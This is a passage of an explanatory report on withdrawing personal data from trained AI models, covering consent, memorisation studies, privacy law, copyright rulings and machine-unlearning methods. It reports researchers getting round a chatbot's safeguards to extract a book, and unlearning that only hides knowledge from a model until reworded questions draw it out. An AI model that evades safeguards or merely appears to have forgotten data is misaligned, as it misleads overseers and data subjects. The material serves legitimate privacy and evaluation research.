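Both biobanks acknowledged the right to withdraw but obscured its limits, according to the summary in Kaaya's thesis. The German biobank's materials implied that it would delete or anonymise all personal data. In its materials, the Finnish biobank conflated withdrawal with the separate right to object under the GDPR and promised to remove all health-related data. Neither law nor practice supported these assurances, partly because a biobank can rely on a legal basis other than consent.

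Two documents can't show how common the problem is, and Kaaya presents them only as illustrations. The findings also rest on an analyst's judgement of what readers would infer. Still, the inferences are plausible, and Kaaya thinks minor changes would have given donors a more accurate picture without making the documents harder to read.

A form from another Finnish institution shows how hard it is to write clearly about this. Blood Service Biobank's *How to exit the Biobank* explains that donors can withdraw consent only until the biobank receives their sample and data. After that, the biobank treats a withdrawal as an objection under the GDPR. On the objection form, Blood Service Biobank (2024) tells donors that it will delete their samples and "all my data" from its register, apart from a record of the objection. This promise covers only the register, but a donor might assume that researchers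 who have already received the data will delete it too. Donors who object can also no longer ask which studies received their samples, so a donor who wanted to pursue those researchers herself would have to ask before sending the form.

Organisations can be more candid than this. Melham and colleagues quote a template from P3G, a Canadian organisation that supports biobanks, which tells participants that data already in a dataset "cannot be destroyed". But this warning is in the information sheet. The template for the consent form, which people sign, tells them only that they are free to withdraw at any time.

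On Miller and Wertheimer's account, misleading wording is enough to undermine the agreement. Kaaya points out that nobody needs to prove that a particular donor misunderstood. A biobank that promised complete deletion therefore can't defend keeping a model by appealing to fair terms, because it led people to believe that withdrawal had no such limit.

### Cut-off dates and terms of service

The paragraph about 1 March would probably pass this test. Ruth could understand it without knowing anything about AI, and she could refuse without losing anything she needed. The university also had a good reason for a cut-off, since it couldn't train a model on a collection that changed every day.

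That reason justifies a date after which the university may start training, but not keeping Ruth's data in the model for ever. Chwang's volunteers had to give up their right to withdraw for the full five minutes because the study would otherwise have been impossible. If the university trains a new model from scratch every two years anyway, it only needs Ruth to wait up to two years for her withdrawal to take effect. A permanent waiver would be more than the research required, though it might be fair if the university could train only once, for instance because it would lose access to the scans when the project closed.

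The waiver should also cover no more than Ruth had in mind. If the centre had told her the model was for diagnosing Alzheimer's disease, she could reasonably complain if an insurer used it to set premiums, even though she had accepted the cut-off.

A signed waiver might carry moral weight without much legal force. Chwang confines his argument to the moral right and leaves open whether the law should let people waive it. If a European organisation relies on consent as its legal basis, Ruth would probably keep her GDPR right to withdraw it, whatever else she had signed.

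Now suppose Ruth had joined an online forum for people with depression. To open an account, she ticked a box accepting 9,000 words of terms. One sentence, two-thirds of the way through, gave the company a permanent and irrevocable licence to use her posts "to develop and improve our services". Years later, the company trains a chatbot on the posts. Ruth asks the company to remove hers, and it points to the licence.

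The company disclosed the term, in that Ruth could have found it, but few people would connect its wording with a chatbot. The company also had no ethics committee to ask whether it needed a permanent licence. Ruth's case is much closer to the mortgage than to the finger clip, because the company wrote the contract, knew far more than its customers about the consequences, and had every reason to know that hardly anyone would read the term.

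Chwang's point about bargaining power also counts against the company. A researcher who can't find volunteers may have to offer better terms, but a forum with two million members won't change its terms for one of them, and Ruth can't get the same support by starting her own. If the forum's competitors have copied the clause, being free to go elsewhere helps her very little. Mill and Hardin described this situation, in which letting individuals agree to something can leave nearly all of them worse off.

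Some companies add such a clause after people have already contributed and treat continued use of the service as acceptance. Logging in to read a message could then cause Ruth to lose control of posts she wrote ten years earlier. A fairer company would ask her separately about AI training, keep the forum open to her if she refused, and leave her old posts out unless she agreed.

### People who accepted no terms

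Developers collect much of the text and many of the images used in AI training by scraping, which means copying web pages automatically. The people who wrote the pages usually have no agreement with the developer. They may have accepted a website's terms, but that agreement was only with the website. Scraping also collects information about people who never posted anything. Ruth's sister might have written about Ruth's illness on her own blog, and a scraper would collect that too.

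A developer might argue that people who publish something on the open web, and don't object, have in effect agreed to its use, as the daydreamer did by staying silent in Miller and Wertheimer's department meeting. The cases differ because she was in the room, the head of department announced what he was about to do, and everyone there knew that silence would count as agreement. Someone who wrote a blog post in 2009 received no such announcement. A notice on the developer's website in 2026 would do little to fix this, since most of the people it concerned would never see it, and the developer might already have trained the model.

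The fair-terms view therefore gives developers no defence against people whose data they scraped. A developer may still have other reasons for keeping the model, but it can't claim that these people accepted limits on withdrawal.

It would also be perverse to give them a weaker claim than Ruth because they have no consent to withdraw. A developer could then avoid demands by never asking for consent, while a biobank that had explained everything honestly would face more of them. The blogger has given nothing up, so she can still ask for whatever Ruth could have asked for before signing the waiver.

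The patients whose records NHS England supplied for Foresight were in a similar position. So are the Australian children whose mothers agreed to the use of their cord blood. Each mother considered the terms for her child, whereas a scraper has nobody consider them, and parents have to make many decisions that their children can't reverse. But a parent's agreement is a better reason for using the cells when the child is five than for refusing her request to withdraw when she is twenty. If a biobank trained a model on children's scans, a fairer deadline for withdrawal would give them some time to decide after they grew up. The biobank would need to keep enough of the other scans to retrain the model without those of anyone who withdrew.

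## Does a trained model still hold or use a person's data?

Ruth's lawyer might insist that her data is still inside the Alzheimer's model, and the university's lawyer might reply that the file contains nothing but numbers. They may not even disagree, because people use "her data is in the model" to mean any of three things:

1. The weights contain a copy of her scan, exact or close, which someone could get out again.
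2. The weights reveal something about her, such as her diagnosis.
3. The weights would have been slightly different without her.

The first claim is about memorisation and the third is about influence. The third is true of almost every contributor, but that doesn't mean either of the others is true.

A model can reveal a fact about a person even if nothing that person contributed states it. *Technologist Roundtable* (Gray and Smith, 2025), a summary of a meeting between computer scientists and privacy regulators, gives the example of a dataset with one sentence stating that Lucy is going to John's house on Saturday and another stating that John's house is in Washington. Neither sentence places Lucy in Washington, but a model trained on both could infer that she will be there on Saturday. A chatbot could likewise reveal Ruth's illness from what her sister wrote on a blog, even if everything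 Ruth had contributed were removed.

### An average and a memorised post

Suppose 40,000 of the centre's volunteers, Ruth among them, took a memory test, and the centre published their average score, which was 100. Ruth scored 120. Removing one value *x* from an average *m* of *n* values lowers the average by

(*x* − *m*) / (*n* − 1)

because the other *n* − 1 values add up to *nm* − *x*. For Ruth this is 20 divided by 39,999, or about 0.0005, so the average falls from 100 to 99.9995. She influenced the published figure, but nobody could work out her score from it or even tell whether she took the test. The exception is someone who has both exact averages, before and after she left. That person could reverse the sum and get 120.

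Now suppose other people had copied Ruth's forum post about her depression to 300 websites, and a company trained a chatbot on all of them. Training on each copy changes the model's weights in much the same way. If a user types the first line of the post, the chatbot might reproduce the rest word for word, including the name of Ruth's street. In this case all three claims are true.

The Alzheimer's model is probably much closer to the average than to the chatbot, though its millions of weights leave room for doubt.

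### How much current models memorise

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin, Guo and colleagues (2025) estimated how much a language model can store. They trained hundreds of models on random strings, which contain no patterns, so a model could only get better at predicting them by storing them. The models stopped improving once they had stored about 3.6 bits per weight (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question).

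The figure comes from text models, so it's only a rough guide to others. If the Alzheimer's model has 10 million weights, it could store about 36 million bits, or 4.5 megabytes. A scan with two million blocks, at one byte each, takes up two megabytes. The model would have room for about two complete scans out of 40,001, so it can't contain copies of most of them, though it could still hold a good deal about a few.

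Large language models have much more storage capacity. Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in 2024, has 70 billion weights. At the same rate, it could store about 60,000 novels' worth of text, or roughly 1/2,000 of the text Meta trained it on.

For a contributor, it matters which items take up that room. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, gave models short passages from books and calculated how likely each model was to continue with the exact words that follow. For 42% of the first Harry Potter book, Llama 3.1 70B had at least an even chance of reproducing the next 50 tokens (words or parts of words). For *Sandman Slim*, a much less famous novel, the share was under 1%. They found that even the largest models they tested had not memorised most books.

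Commercial chatbots can also reproduce long texts. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper, Koyejo and colleagues tried to recover the same Harry Potter book from several chatbots sold in 2025 and since replaced by newer models. They recovered about 96% of it almost word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after getting round its safeguards, and about 77% from Gemini 2.5 Pro without needing to. They recovered only about 4% from GPT-4.1 before it refused to continue. Because of that refusal, the low figure doesn't show that GPT-4.1 had memorised less of the book than the others.

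Books are an extreme case, because the internet is full of copies and quotations of popular ones. Research on medical data is closer to Ruth's situation. Dar, Seyfarth, Ayx and colleagues (2025), in *Unconditional latent diffusion models memorize patient imaging data*, trained image generators on several collections of medical scans. Developers hope that such generators will produce artificial scans that researchers can share in place of real ones. The generators memorised about 37% of the patients' images, and about 69% of the scans they produced were copies of a real patient's. Larger collections and smaller models reduced memorisation, while training for too long increased it.

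The Alzheimer's model returns only a number, so nobody could get a picture of Ruth's brain from it as directly as from a model that generates scans. But the result shows that removing names from scans before training may achieve little if the model can reproduce the scans.

In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues (2025) tested a model that, like Foresight, was trained on electronic health records. They tried to distinguish leaks about individual patients from ordinary medical inference. The model revealed more about a patient when the questioner already knew more, which makes some leaks less worrying than they sound. If a stranger needs the dates and results of a dozen of Ruth's blood tests before the model reveals a thirteenth, they already have most of her file. It would be much more worrying if an employer could learn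 of a psychiatric admission using only her age and postcode.

### Which records are most at risk

Repetition is the best-documented cause of memorisation. Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues (2023) found in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* that models reproduced more of their training text when they were larger, when the text appeared more often in the training data, and when the tester supplied a longer opening passage. Image models show the same pattern, but another team led by Carlini recovered only about a hundred images when it tested Stable Diffusion, an image generator, on 350,000 of its most repeated training images.

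Developers therefore often delete duplicates before training. But models also memorise items for other reasons, such as novelty, as one expert pointed out in a discussion that Gray and Smith summarise.

The training steps explain why an unusual record is at risk. If Ruth's scan looks like thousands of others, the model can lower its error on her scan by learning what they have in common. But suppose she has a malformation that no other volunteer has, and developed Alzheimer's disease although the rest of her scan looks healthy. No general pattern predicts her label, so the error on her scan stays high, and training keeps adjusting the weights until they fit her scan in particular. Vitaly Feldman argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020) that some memorisation may be unavoidable in a highly accurate model, because rare cases make up a large share of many real datasets and a model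 may need to memorise them to handle similar cases later.

The average risk across contributors is therefore a poor guide to any one person's risk. A university could truthfully say that its model had memorised fewer than one scan in a thousand, yet the forty or so people whose scans were memorised might mostly be patients with rare diseases, who are also the easiest to identify.

Differential privacy limits memorisation of unusual records as well as common ones. Google used it from the beginning to train VaultGemma, a language model with a billion weights released in 2025, and Google's tests detected no memorisation. However, differential privacy reduced the model's quality, which Google judged comparable to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier.

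### Privacy regulators' answers

The GDPR covers information that relates to an identifiable person, so it does not apply to a model just because a person's data influenced the weights. Regulators have disagreed about whether it applies when the model has memorised that data.

In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, that these models store no personal data. Developers break text into tokens before training, and the weights record how tokens relate to one another. The authority argued that neither the tokens nor their relations carry information about a particular person, unlike IP addresses and other identifiers that European courts have treated as personal data. It knew that researchers had extracted personal details from models, but thought this could take disproportionate effort, and the GDPR considers only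 the means that people are reasonably likely to use to identify someone.

Hamburg concluded from this that storing a model does not count as processing personal data. It also concluded that people can demand access to or erasure of a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not the model itself, and that a developer's unlawful training of a model does not make it unlawful for somebody else to use it.

The argument from fragments seems too strong. A compressed file also breaks a letter into pieces that mean nothing separately, but it still contains the letter because a computer can put it back together. Hamburg's point about effort is better, but it depends on the model. It applies quite well to the average contributor to a large language model, but poorly to Ruth's much-copied forum post.

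The EDPB took a more cautious position in its Opinion 28/2024 that December. It accepted that a model can absorb personal data into its weights even if the developer never meant it to. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that someone could extract personal data about the people whose data trained it, and very unlikely that a user could obtain such data by querying the model, on purpose or by accident. Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. They can ask for documents showing how the developer chose and cleaned the data, what it did to limit memorisation, and how resistant the model is to attacks.

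California's Assembly Bill 1008, in force since January 2025, amended the state's consumer privacy law to say that personal information can exist in abstract digital formats, such as compressed files and "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information". A model's weights can therefore be covered even though no one can read a person's name in them.

The law's wording is unclear in places. The Alzheimer's model outputs a risk estimate for every patient who has a scan, which is information about that patient, not about Ruth. A sensible reading would cover a system only if it can output information about the person making the request. The law also applies to "AI systems", so a company might argue that a reliable filter puts its chatbot outside the definition, even if the model's weights have memorised personal information. The law may not help Ruth either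 way, because it generally applies to businesses above a certain size and not to universities, and its right of deletion covers information that a business collected from the person.

European law could still change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. White explains in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that under one amendment data would not necessarily be personal just because someone could use it to identify an individual. The hospital has never known who Ruth is and may have no means of finding out, so it could have argued that the weights were not personal data in its hands, even if they were in the university's.

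Member states rejected that change. Their common position, announced on 21 October in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), keeps the present definition of personal data. According to White, the position also adds safeguards for using sensitive data to train AI models and clarifies the legal grounds for training. The Council and the European Parliament can begin negotiating once the Parliament settles its own position. In early December 2026 the package was still a proposal and the existing definition applied.

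### Copyright cases

Courts have examined the contents of model weights most closely in copyright cases. These rulings don't decide what happens to Ruth's scan, because copyright protects an author's work, not a person's privacy. But the judges had to decide what it means for a model to contain something, which also matters for privacy.

In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI and for GEMA, a society that collects royalties for songwriters. The case concerned nine song lyrics, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* reports that the court found two of OpenAI's models contained the lyrics in reproducible form, and held that this memorisation was a reproduction under copyright law. OpenAI was therefore liable for storing the lyrics in the weights as well as for reproducing them in answers.

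Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* adds that the court accepted that removing training data from a model is hard, but still required the developer to prevent further infringements. The ruling offers little support to a developer who argues that withdrawal can't be applied to a model for technical reasons.

In July 2026, the same court went further in a second GEMA case, against the music generator Suno, which now has to pay damages (Rath, *Klage der Gema*, 2026). The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court compared the model to JPEG images and MP3 recordings, which count as copies even though they discard some detail to save space. On this reasoning, a model contains a song if people can get the song back out of it.

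The High Court in London appears to have reached the opposite conclusion in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, also in November 2025. Getty, a picture agency, complained that Stability AI had trained Stable Diffusion on its photographs. The judge, Joanna Smith, found that the model did not store any of Getty's works and that its weights were "purely the product of the patterns and features" learned in training, according to the passage quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory.

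The Munich and London courts had different evidence before them. GEMA could show that the model output lyrics, whereas Getty, according to Grünecker's *AI and Copyright Law*, seems to have been unable to show output that was clearly memorised. William Fry's *Getty Images v Stability AI* adds that Getty did not argue that the model stored its photographs. The Freelance sees a direct contradiction between the two courts, but a lawyer could accept both findings, since one model may have memorised nine popular lyrics while another may not have memorised a particular agency's pictures.

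Getty's argument bears on withdrawal because it didn't depend on a photograph remaining in the model. Getty contended that the model was an infringing copy because making the weights would have infringed its copyright. The judge rejected this, but Getty received permission that December to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy" (Tobitt, 2025). The case reached the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* (2026). The OpenAI ruling isn't final either, and the case summary lists it as pending before Munich's higher regional court.

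The EU's highest court may eventually settle some of this. The Hungarian publisher Like Company brought a case against Google, and Advocate General Maciej Szpunar gave his opinion on 3 November 2026, which advises the court but doesn't bind it. He recommended that the court decline to answer the questions about training. One reason was that nothing showed Google had trained on the publisher's articles, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026).

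Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, addressed training anyway, but warned that some of his views on it were provisional. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, Szpunar's position is that an exception for text and data mining usually permits training on protected works, unless the developer took them from obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites. Even if the court agrees, its judgment would settle whether copyright law lets developers copy works for training, but not whether a model holds personal data.

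### Consequences for the four views

The future-use view is easiest to defend if Hamburg is right, because the centre can then delete Ruth's record and nothing of hers remains in the model. The view is much harder to defend under the Munich reasoning. Its supporters already accept that the centre must destroy her scan. If the weights contain a recoverable copy, they also store the scan, and calling the model finished work doesn't explain why that copy may stay.

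These answers give the removal view only limited support. The EDPB, California and the Munich court all ask what someone could get out of a model, and none treats the data's influence on the model as enough by itself. Getty's argument on appeal comes closest, because under it a model would be unlawful because of how it was made. But Ruth agreed to the use of her data, while Getty never permitted the copying it complains of. Even a complete victory for Getty would therefore help Ruth only if withdrawing consent could make the original training wrongful, and under the GDPR, processing that took place before the withdrawal stays lawful.

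The EDPB's test is very close to the protection view and would apply to the hospital as well as the university. If the model had memorised Ruth's scan, the hospital would be holding personal data about a woman it had never heard of, and a filter on the university's website would not change that. Hamburg's answer would let both institutions focus on outputs, even though anyone with a copy of the weights can bypass a filter.

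On the fair-terms view, the distinction affects what a consent form needs to say. Ruth could reasonably agree to her influence on the model being permanent, but a form that told her only this would not be a fair basis for keeping a copy of her scan in a file that strangers can download. The centre would also have to tell her that the model might memorise her scan, and what the university would do if it found that this had happened.

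### Testing a particular model

Someone has to test a model to find out whether it still holds or uses a person's data, because inspecting the weights or reasoning about models in general can't settle the question. One successful test is enough to prove memorisation, for example if the tester supplies the opening of a record and the model completes it. A failed test is much weaker evidence that the data is absent, because a more persistent tester or a better method might still extract it. The tester also needs access to the weights, since tests of a public chatbot can't distinguish a model that has memorised nothing from one with a filter that blocks memorised text.

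Even an apparent success needs a comparison. A chatbot that completes a nursery rhyme would probably do so whichever copy its developer had left out. Zhang, Ippolito, Lee and colleagues (2023) propose a measure that allows for this in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*:

memorisation of an item = average performance on it by models trained with it − average performance on it by models trained without it

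The university could apply this to Ruth by training twenty versions of the Alzheimer's model, each on a random half of the scans. About ten would be trained on hers. If those ten give her an average risk of 0.91 and the others give 0.34, the model has learned something specific to Ruth. If the figures are 0.35 and 0.34, including her scan made little difference to her result. The university could use the same twenty versions to test every other volunteer, including those with rare conditions, whose results would be hidden in an average over the whole collection.

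This is affordable for a small medical model but not for a chatbot that costs millions to train. Developers of large models can instead plant invented records in the training data, some once and others ten or a hundred times, and find out how many repetitions it takes before the model reproduces one. The result is an estimate for similar real records, but it doesn't show whether the model would reproduce a particular person's record.

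Both methods have to be planned early. Invented records help only if the developer adds them before training. The comparison for Ruth requires her scan, which the centre will destroy when she withdraws, so the university may be unable to run it if it waits for her request. It would do better to test every volunteer's scan before putting the model online, while it still has the data and nobody else has the weights.

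## Can one person's influence be removed from a model?

The university can remove Ruth's influence from the Alzheimer's model by training a new one from scratch on the other 40,000 scans. Hardly anyone disputes that this works. Researchers have spent the past decade looking for cheaper ways to get the same result, partly because many developers can't afford to start again.

### What counts as removal

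Computer scientists have discussed machine unlearning since 2015, but the withdrawal email that James Zou received from UK Biobank prompted some of the most influential early work. *Making AI Forget You* (Ginart, Guan and colleagues, 2019), which Zou co-wrote, reproduces the email on its first page and then defines what a developer would have to do to delete someone's data from a model.

Exact unlearning means changing a trained model so that the result has the same probability distribution as a model trained by the same procedure on the full set of data without the withdrawn data.

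The definition refers to a distribution because training is partly random. The team starts from random weights and shuffles the scans, so training twice on the same 40,000 scans would produce two different files, and neither would be the only possible model without Ruth. Training could produce a vast range of files, some more likely than others. Unlearning is exact if it produces each of them with the same probability as retraining would.

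Approximate unlearning only requires the two distributions to be close. The developer chooses how to measure the distance between them and sets a tolerance that the distance must stay within. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, accept that several measures are reasonable and that a developer may compare either weights or answers, as long as the comparison is with retraining without F.

The choice of measure matters a great deal for one person among 40,001. If the university compared only average accuracy, it would probably find no difference between its current model and one trained without Ruth, and it could declare her influence removed without changing the model.

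Both definitions also require an exact list of what to remove. If Ruth had two scans under different code numbers, or if 300 websites had copied her forum post, F would have to include both scans, or every copy of the post. *Forgetting Similar Samples* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a developer removes an item but leaves similar ones in the training data, such as paraphrases of a question and its answer. Most unlearning methods left some of the removed item's effect in place, and so did retraining from scratch in the paper's tests on image models.

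Xu and colleagues conclude that even retraining can fall short of true unlearning. That seems right if copies of Ruth's own post remain in the training data, because the company should have found them. But the conclusion goes too far if what remains is scans of other people whose brains resemble hers, because those volunteers are entitled to leave their data in.

### What retraining costs

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) reports training a language model with 7 billion weights on 512 specialised chips for three days. That is about 37,000 chip-hours, or roughly $92,000 at $2.50 per chip-hour. At that price, retraining after each of 400 withdrawals would cost nearly $37 million a year.

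Many commercial models are much larger. Retraining them is often prohibitively expensive, according to *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024).

Ginart and colleagues list several kinds of simpler models that allow quick, exact deletion without retraining. In a linear model, such as a heart-attack risk score, a formula can undo one person's contribution. Other programs keep the original records and look up the most similar ones whenever someone asks a question. Deleting a record also removes its influence on every later answer.

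Ginart and colleagues' method is for clustering, which sorts records into groups. Suppose the centre divided its volunteers into ten groups with similar blood test results and described each group by its average. As it calculates these averages, the method rounds them to points on a grid. Removing one person from a group of thousands shifts the average so little that the rounded figure usually stays the same. The program checks whether the removal would have changed a rounded figure, and recalculates everything only if so. Across six datasets, this and a related method were on average more than 100 times faster than full recalculation, and the groups were about as good.

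Rounding works best for models with few parameters that were trained on many records. The Alzheimer's model has millions of parameters and was trained on only 40,001 scans, so the university would need another method.

### Training on separate shards

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, designed a method with neural networks in mind. They call it SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated. The university would have had to adopt it before training:

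1. The team divides the scans at random into 20 shards of about 2,000. Each scan goes into only one shard.
2. It trains a separate model on each shard. The 20 models share nothing while they train, so Ruth's scan influences only one of them.
3. It divides every shard into, say, 50 slices of about 40 scans. Each model trains on the first slice, then on the first two together, and so on. The team saves the weights before adding each new slice.
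4. When a patient has a scan, all 20 models estimate the risk, and the software averages their estimates.

Suppose Ruth's scan is in slice 30 of shard 7. When she withdraws, the team goes back to the weights it saved just before adding slice 30 and retrains shard 7's model from that point without her scan. The other 19 models stay as they are. This is exact unlearning, because her scan never affected any of the weights that the team keeps. The team needs a record of where her scan was used but not the scan itself, so the centre can delete the scan immediately.

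Retraining one shard takes a twentieth of the work of retraining everything. Slicing cuts that work by about a third on average, and by more if Ruth's slice came late in the training.

Most of the saving disappears when many people withdraw. Each withdrawal has a 95% chance of missing any particular shard, so the chance that 50 random withdrawals all miss it is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. The expected number of shards that the team must retrain is therefore

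20 × (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) ≈ 18

If the university handled the 50 requests together, it would save less than a tenth of the computation needed for full retraining, not counting any savings from slicing.

The university could instead act on each request as it arrived, but 400 withdrawals a year would mean retraining 400 shards, which is as much work as training on the whole collection 20 times. Retraining everything once a year would take far less work, but Ruth would wait six months on average for her influence to be removed, whereas SISA could remove it within days. Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding saves time only while the number of requests is less than about three times the number of shards. With 20 shards and 400 withdrawals a year, the university would pass that point in under two months.

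Splitting the data can also make the model less accurate. Bourtoule and colleagues tested SISA with 20 shards and 50 slices. On shopping records, it handled eight requests 4.63 times faster than retraining, and on photographs of house numbers, it handled 18 requests 2.45 times faster. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points on both datasets. On ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs in 1,000 categories, SISA was only 1.36 times faster for 39 requests, and accuracy fell by more than 19 points.

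Starting each shard's model from one already trained on other data could reduce that loss to about two points. But every shard would then share the starting model, so SISA can't remove the influence of anyone whose data trained it.

Rare conditions would be a particular concern for the university. If 60 of its volunteers had the same unusual form of dementia, each of the 20 models would be trained on data from about three of them, and averaging the models' poor estimates might still produce a poor one.

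### Limits set before training

Other methods try to adjust an ordinary trained model without going back to the data of everyone who stayed. In one method that Bourtoule and colleagues describe, the developer estimates how far the withdrawn record moved the weights, moves them back in a single step and adds random noise to hide any remaining trace. The developer can prove that the result is close to what retraining would produce, but the proof works best for simple models. Calculating the step also requires Ruth's scan, so the centre would have to keep the scan until the university had finished.

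Differential privacy limits each person's influence on the model during training, before anyone asks to withdraw. To use it, the university would change the last step of each training round. The program would cap each scan's gradient so that no single scan could move the weights far, then add enough random noise to the sum of the gradients to obscure any one person's contribution.

The resulting guarantee covers every possible set of results, S:

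Pr[A(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D without Ruth) is in S] + δ

The same must hold with the two models swapped, and for every volunteer, not just Ruth. The number ε (epsilon) sets how strong the protection is, and δ (delta) is a very small allowance for failure. If ε is 0.1, including Ruth's scan can make any result at most about 11% more likely, apart from δ. If ε is 1, it can make a result up to about 2.7 times as likely.

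Some researchers define approximate unlearning with the same inequality as differential privacy. By that definition, a model trained with strong differential privacy has unlearned Ruth before she withdraws. In *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*, Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026) note that a developer could meet such a definition by releasing one well-protected result and ignoring every later deletion request.

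Differential privacy may satisfy people who hold the protection view, but not those who hold the removal view. Bourtoule and colleagues insist that unlearning should reduce a person's contribution to zero. Differential privacy could do this only if ε were zero for everybody, and the model would then learn nothing from anyone's scan.

The guarantee also weakens when a group of people withdraws. The ε in the formula grows in proportion to the group's size, so an ε of 0.1 for one volunteer becomes 5 for 50 volunteers. Their combined data could make a result almost 150 times as likely. A developer who expected hundreds of withdrawals would need to set a much lower ε at the start, which means adding more noise.

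Noise makes a model less accurate, as Google found with VaultGemma. Accuracy would probably fall most for patients with rare conditions, since noise that hides one person's scan may also hide a pattern that only a few people share. The university would have to retrain the Alzheimer's model to add this protection.

### What "unlearning" means for chatbots

Bogen and colleagues say developers of generative AI use "unlearning" for two different things, removing the influence of training data and suppressing outputs. Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the term for removing influence. They argue that much of the unlearning work on language models tries only to control behaviour, for instance by making certain answers less likely, scrambling the model's calculations on a topic, replacing one fact with another or training the model to refuse.

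These methods can be useful, but success at one task doesn't guarantee success at the other. A chatbot retrained without any of Ruth's posts could still reveal her illness if it had learned about it from her sister's blog. And if a company trained its chatbot never to discuss Ruth, the chatbot could still use what it learned from her posts to write convincingly about depression.

Yoon and colleagues give a similar example. Suppose a developer trains a model on worked solutions to math problems that it had no right to use, then teaches the model not to answer those problems. A test using the same problems would suggest that the solutions were gone, even if the model could still solve many other problems because of them. To find out how much of the ability came from the solutions, the developer would have to compare the model with one trained without them.

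China Science Daily's *删了聊天记录，大模型就真的忘了吗？* (2026) describes a recent method from Hefei University of Technology. The researchers train a model that handles text and images to answer "I don't know" to questions about chosen people, then filter out the weight changes that would most damage its other abilities. They tested the method on 1,000 invented people and on medical images of eyes, and found that the model answered fluently and was less likely to give away details under persistent questioning. Shi Zenglin, who led the work, acknowledges that a model that answers "I don't know" may only have learned to refuse. The method is behaviour control by Yoon and colleagues' definition, though it may be effective as such.

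*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026), a study involving Microsoft researchers, tested how well such methods work when someone tries to get round them. Microsoft Research publicised it in *Forgotten, or just hidden?* in November 2026. The researchers started with a language model of about 3 billion weights and trained it on 4,000 questions and answers about 200 fictional authors from an existing test, TOFU. Because the authors are fictional, the model could not have learned about them from the web. The researchers then tried six methods for making the model forget some of the authors.

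Two methods changed only what the model received along with each question, and they did poorly, especially when there were more authors to forget. The other four changed the model's weights. When Gupta and colleagues asked ordinary questions, three of these four produced answers statistically very similar to those of a model that had never learned about the authors to be forgotten.

They then tested those four methods on 40 questions about two of the authors, using a second AI model to reword the questions to draw out the answers. A third model classified between 72.8% and 84.3% of the responses as revealing the information, depending on the method. The figure was 87.5% for the model with no unlearning, so by this measure the methods had achieved very little.

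These percentages are probably less exact than they look. When a person checked ten of the responses, the judge's verdict was right in seven, and two of the three errors counted a plausible but wrong answer as a leak. A model that had no information about the two authors would presumably produce some plausible guesses too, so the gap between 72.8% and zero overstates how much information remained. When the researchers simply translated the questions into seven other languages, they found leaks in only about 3% of responses, though they used a different measure. The study also tested only one small model, on facts it had learned in a short extra round of training, so the rates could differ for a large commercial chatbot.

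新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026) also reports that Anthropic examined 23 models from which other unlearning methods had supposedly removed dangerous knowledge, and that 14 still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had previously got right.

Stronger methods can damage the rest of the model. China Science Daily describes an earlier method that left a model repeating a single word, whether it was asked where someone lived or what colour their hair was in a photograph. Such a model would score well on a test that measured only how much personal information it revealed. In *Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and Fleming (2025) looked for less obvious damage. In the worst case, unlearned models gave irrelevant or nonsensical replies to 98.7% of test questions that the original model could answer.

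A company can honestly promise Ruth that it will make its chatbot less likely to repeat her post, and it can improve its methods if someone gets round them. But it would be dishonest to say that this removes her data from the model.

### Effects on people who stay

Even perfect retraining can harm someone else. Suppose five patients at a small clinic took a memory test and scored 90, 95, 100, 110 and 120. The clinic published the median, 100. Ruth, who scored 120, then withdrew, and the clinic published a new median based on the other four scores. One convention is to take the lower of the two middle values, which here is 95. Ruth's withdrawal therefore revealed the score of another patient, who hadn't asked for any change.

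Cohen and colleagues illustrate their argument with the simple example of a median, but accept that it is a poor test because a median always reveals someone's value. They therefore construct a task that a developer can perform once with differential privacy. They prove that if the developer then publishes a perfectly retrained result after every deletion, someone who controls a very small number of the records can reconstruct almost all the others. This person chooses which of their own records to withdraw so that each new result reveals something different about the people who stay.

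A faster unlearning method wouldn't prevent this, because the problem lies in the model that retraining produces. However, Cohen and colleagues designed the task to make their point, and their proof doesn't show that anyone could do the same with an Alzheimer's model. An attacker would also need to control several contributors and see the result after each withdrawal. Controlling several contributors would be difficult at a biobank, which knows its volunteers, but easier on a website where anyone can open multiple accounts. Updating the model once a year, rather than after each withdrawal, would give an attacker fewer results to compare.

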